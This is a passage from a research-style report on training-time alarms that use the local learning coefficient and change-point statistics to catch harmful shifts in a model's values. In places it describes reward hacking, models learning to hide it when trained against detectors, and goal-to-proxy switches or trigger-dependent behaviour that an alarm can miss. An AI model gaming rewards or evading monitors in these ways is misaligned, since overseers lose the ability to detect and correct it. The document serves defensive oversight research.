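The correct score is the sum of the ten inputs divided by $\sqrt{10}$, and it equals $x_2$ throughout training. When $a=1$ and $b=0$, the model uses the goal, the data constrain ten combinations of parameters, and the LLC is 5. When $a=0$ and $b=1$, the model uses the proxy, the ten weights no longer matter, and the LLC is 1. The model can switch between the goal and the proxy with no change in training loss, but the LLC would reveal the switch.

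Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect such differences in practice because human values have many edge cases. They also point out that developers often compress finished models to run on phones or robots, trading accuracy for simplicity. Compression could therefore favor the shortcut after training, when an alarm that monitors only the training run is no longer operating.

Experiments with small models support the idea that solutions can differ in complexity while fitting the training data equally well. In Wang and Murfet's work on nested parentheses, two algorithms gave the same answer on every training example, and changing the gap between their LLCs changed which one the networks learned. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the LLC fell during the same two stages in which the model got worse on large inputs. Both experiments concerned behavior that the training data did not determine,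 though neither involved values.

A fall of 4 in the LLC would still be hard to distinguish from noise as large as that regression model's, and networks also become simpler for harmless reasons. The refined LLC could help by excluding unrelated parts of the network and the data. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher refined LLCs on code, where patterns often repeat, and that heads specializing in sequences uncommon in code would have lower values.

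For a value-relevant change, the developers would need data on which the old and new values lead to different behavior. With those data, they should first compare the checkpoints' losses or outputs, because this takes little compute and works even when the two solutions are equally complex. The refined LLC would then be most useful for finding which components had changed. It could also reveal a change in complexity on data where the outputs still agreed, as they do throughout training in the ten-input example.

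## Setting the alarm and acting on it

The plateau procedure can't serve as a live alarm, because it uses later checkpoints to place each boundary. Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the whole run, so the curve's slope at any step depends partly on later estimates. Even without smoothing, a boundary has to be flatter than the points on both sides, which nobody can check until the next estimates arrive. A live alarm needs a rule that uses only the estimates available so far, and developers should settle that rule before training starts.

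### Checkpoints, data and a baseline

Closely spaced checkpoints allow an earlier alarm but take more compute, so it helps to know roughly when a problem is likely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking will become dominant as a model learns to code by reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper's simulator, trained on a handful of smaller runs, predicts the median onset with an error of about 11 percent. But the onset varied substantially between repeated runs, so a developer who saves extra checkpoints around the forecast should cover a wide window.

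The developer should measure every checkpoint on the same data and with the same sampler settings, since a new sample of text could change the estimate even if the model stayed the same. One sample should come from the ordinary training data, and others from situations where a change in values would matter.

The LLC also rises and falls in harmless runs, so the alarm should respond to departures from an ordinary run. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, takes the change in a signal since the last checkpoint, subtracts the median change in several ordinary runs over the same period, and divides by those runs' typical spread. Kakati also tried a simpler baseline, the early part of the monitored run itself, but 7 of the 26 changes that the alarms were supposed to catch began during that part, so the baseline included the start of those changes.

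Fine-tuning is short, so developers can easily produce ordinary runs. They can't afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model, and smaller models trained on the same data are probably the best substitute. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a bad behavior as having emerged during fine-tuning only if its increase is statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift under harmless fine-tuning. Significance alone would be too weak a condition, because a large enough test can detect a trivial drift.

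Developers can measure how often an alarm fires falsely on ordinary runs, but they need harmful runs to find out what it misses. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted their activation monitor without any of the harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the only other dataset that had misaligned all four models, it missed 68 percent.

### The threshold

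The developer has to set the alarm's threshold before the run, because a threshold chosen afterward can always be made to fit what happened. Kakati sets it at 1.1 times the highest value that the alarm's statistic reached in four ordinary runs. If a fifth ordinary run resembles those four, it has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding their highest value, and the extra 10 percent lowers the risk of a false alarm somewhat. Without that margin, the developer would need 19 ordinary runs to bring the risk down to 1 in 20.

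The threshold should limit false alarms over a whole run, because small risks accumulate. With an independent 5 percent risk at each of 100 checkpoints, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Risks also accumulate when an alarm monitors many parts of a network. If a developer monitored all 144 components of Pythia-1B, each with an independent 1 percent risk, at least one would trigger a false alarm at 76 percent of checkpoints. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) flags an epoch if a measure of how well any layer separates the classes changes by more than 5 percent of its starting value. The study did not test a full range of thresholds.

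### Cumulative sums and Bayesian detection

A single noisy estimate is weak evidence, so change-point methods combine several. The cumulative sum method adds up departures from the baseline. Let $v_t$ be the departure at checkpoint $t$, in standard deviations of the noise. The sum is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + v_t - 0.5),$$

and the alarm fires when it exceeds the threshold. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary noise from building up, and a matching sum with the sign of $v_t$ reversed detects falls. The table shows the average performance of the two sums together, assuming independent noise that follows a bell curve.

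| Threshold | Checkpoints until a false alarm | Checkpoints needed to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6 |
| 4 | 168 | 8 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 |
| 6 | about 1,290 | 12 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection by about two checkpoints and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer.

Hoogland and colleagues' regression model illustrates how much lead time a live rule can lose. The model's LLC peaked at step 40,000, and the model began to get worse on large inputs at around step 75,000. Suppose that the LLC would have stayed level in an ordinary run, that it fell steadily by 12.3 from its peak until step 126,000, and that the noise had a standard deviation of 4.2. With a threshold of 4 and a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, the alarm would fire at about step 90,000, some 15,000 steps after the model began to get worse. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps,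 it would fire at about step 70,000, some 5,000 steps before. But the closer spacing takes five times as much compute and would produce a false alarm every 168,000 steps on average, instead of every 840,000.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a different method, which tracks the probability of each possible length of time since the last change. Each new estimate raises the probability of the lengths that predicted it well, and the method also allows for a change having just occurred. Suppose a developer expects a change once in 200 checkpoints, and the latest estimate is 20 times more probable if one has just happened. The probability of a change rises only to about 9 percent, but after three such estimates in a row it is about 98 percent.

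This caution is useful because LLC sampling sometimes produces outliers. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a single outlier can set off detectors based on likelihood ratios, including cumulative sums. However, Adams and MacKay assume that the level after a change is independent of the data before it. An LLC curve usually continues from its previous level, so their method would need some adaptation.

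### A test with known answers

Kakati tested live change detection on training curves where the right answers were known, using small image encoders that learn to summarize images without labels. A simulator generated the images from three known quantities, two for shape and one for energy, so Kakati could measure at each checkpoint how well a simple linear readout recovered them from the encoder's activations. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout improved and then abruptly got worse, while the training loss fell throughout.

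Kakati applied cumulative sums and two related methods to the loss and other label-free signals, including effective rank and intrinsic dimension. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of a decline. The best combinations of signal and method, chosen after the fact, caught 9 of 26 declines in time, but they also raised false alarms in two to seven of the 13 runs without a decline. Alarms based on the training loss caught at most four declines.

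One signal did much better by accident. It measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread across the encoder's activations, and Kakati had mistakenly grouped images that shared an energy but not a shape. With these groups, the signal caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm. Building such groups requires knowing which quantities matter, so the signal could not serve as a monitor in real training. But its success suggests that the detection methods were adequate and that most of the signals contained too little information about the decline. The test did not include the LLC, and it covered losses of readable information rather than value-relevant changes.

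### How many alarms would be right

Value-relevant changes are probably rare, so even a good alarm can be false most of the time. Suppose a developer measures 1,000 checkpoints, of which 5 carry a value-relevant change. The alarm fires on 4 of those 5 and on 5 percent of the other 995. That makes about 54 alarms, of which only 4, or about 7 percent, mark a value-relevant change.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent. Even with no false alarms, the developer would need to test 750 ordinary checkpoints to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below that.

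A second test that takes little compute can filter the alarms instead. The table adds Nghiem and colleagues' activation monitor to the example, which has miss and false-alarm rates of about 2 percent each. The calculation treats the two tests' errors as independent.

| Rule | Changes found, of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC alarm alone | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Activation test alone, at every checkpoint | 4.9 | 20 | 20% |
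| Both must fire | 3.9 | 1 | 80% |
| Either may fire | almost 5 | 69 | 7% |

Requiring both tests to fire reduces about 54 alarms to 5, of which 4 are correct. The improvement would be smaller if the same harmless events triggered both tests. For example, if the activation test also flagged 40 percent of the LLC's false alarms, only about one in six of the remaining alarms would be correct.

In this example, the activation test alone beats the LLC alone and uses much less compute. The LLC would be worth its extra compute mainly if it detected changes that the chosen activation directions missed, but requiring both tests to fire would discard those detections. Developers could therefore investigate immediately when both fire, and put alarms from the LLC alone in a slower queue.

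Counting false alarms by checkpoint can also penalize early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor flagged five safe checkpoints, all from runs that later became dangerous.

### What to do when the alarm fires

Staff should agree on the response before the run, when they aren't yet under pressure to keep it going. A reasonable order is:

1. Keep the checkpoints from just before and just after the alarm, along with the optimizer's state and the order of the data. Rerunning the same code may not reproduce the change exactly.
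2. Repeat the LLC estimate at both checkpoints with several new random seeds. If the difference disappears, it was probably noise.
3. Compare the two checkpoints' losses on separate kinds of data, and their outputs on the same inputs.
4. Find the components that changed, using refined LLCs or by removing components one at a time.
5. Test behavior and activations on unusual inputs, especially ones where the intended goal and a likely proxy call for different actions.

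If these tests find only a harmless new skill, training can continue, with a new baseline so that the same change does not keep setting off the alarm.

If the tests find harmful behavior, developers can roll back to the earlier checkpoint. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, the last safe checkpoint typically came between steps 8 and 24 of 40, when the models had already learned most of the task. Rolling back may therefore sacrifice little task performance if the developer is willing to stop training there. Continuing on the same data would probably bring the change back. Developers can test this by repeating that part of training with a different random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing seeds to find out whether a transition is consistent across runs.

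Changing the data addresses the cause more directly, but knowing which examples to remove is hard. In *Alignment Forecasting*, an AI classifier flagged suspicious examples in UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset. Models trained without them usually did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment, but an audit of open-ended conversations found little advantage. After changing the data, developers should run the behavioral tests again instead of relying on the absence of an alarm.

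In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Staff would then pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Pausing by default would also suit an LLC alarm, but the investigation would take longer, because repeating the LLC estimates for a large model can take hours even with the sampling chains running in parallel.

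### Training until the alarm is silent

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that training went safely if developers have adjusted the training to avoid alarms. Suppose a team restarts from an earlier checkpoint after every alarm, making small changes each time, until an attempt finishes without an alarm. If 10 percent of attempts produce a harmful change and the alarm catches 80 percent of those, about 2 percent of the attempts without an alarm are harmful, so retrying helps. But if the data cause a harmful change in 90 percent of attempts, 64 percent of the attempts without an alarm are harmful, because retrying then mostly selects harmful changes that the alarm misses.

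Choosing checkpoints by a signal can go badly, as it did with Kakati's encoders. On eight of the eleven signals Kakati compared in detail, the runs that declined looked better after the decline than the runs that didn't decline. The checkpoint with the lowest loss always came after the decline had started, and choosing it worked no better than taking the last checkpoint.

Training directly against a detector also risks teaching the model to evade it. Deng and colleagues write that interventions during training give models an incentive to hide reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that monitors should track deep structural properties that are hard to get around, because models can easily game measures of their outputs.

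Training can get around an LLC alarm even though the LLC doesn't depend on what the model writes. The goal-and-proxy model, for example, can move from goal to proxy without changing its LLC. If a network can earn the same reward through a change that alters the LLC or through one that doesn't, a penalty on LLC changes favors the one the alarm can't detect. The estimator can also miss changes, such as when behavior depends on a trigger missing from the sampled data.

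Developers can still use an alarm to improve training if they fix the cause the investigation finds and don't use the signal itself as a training target. They should record how many times they adjust the run in response to alarms. They should also reserve some behavioral and activation tests that they don't use to make those adjustments, and run these tests only on the model they intend to keep. If that model fails a reserved test and the team then adjusts the training to pass it, the team needs a new reserved test for the next model.
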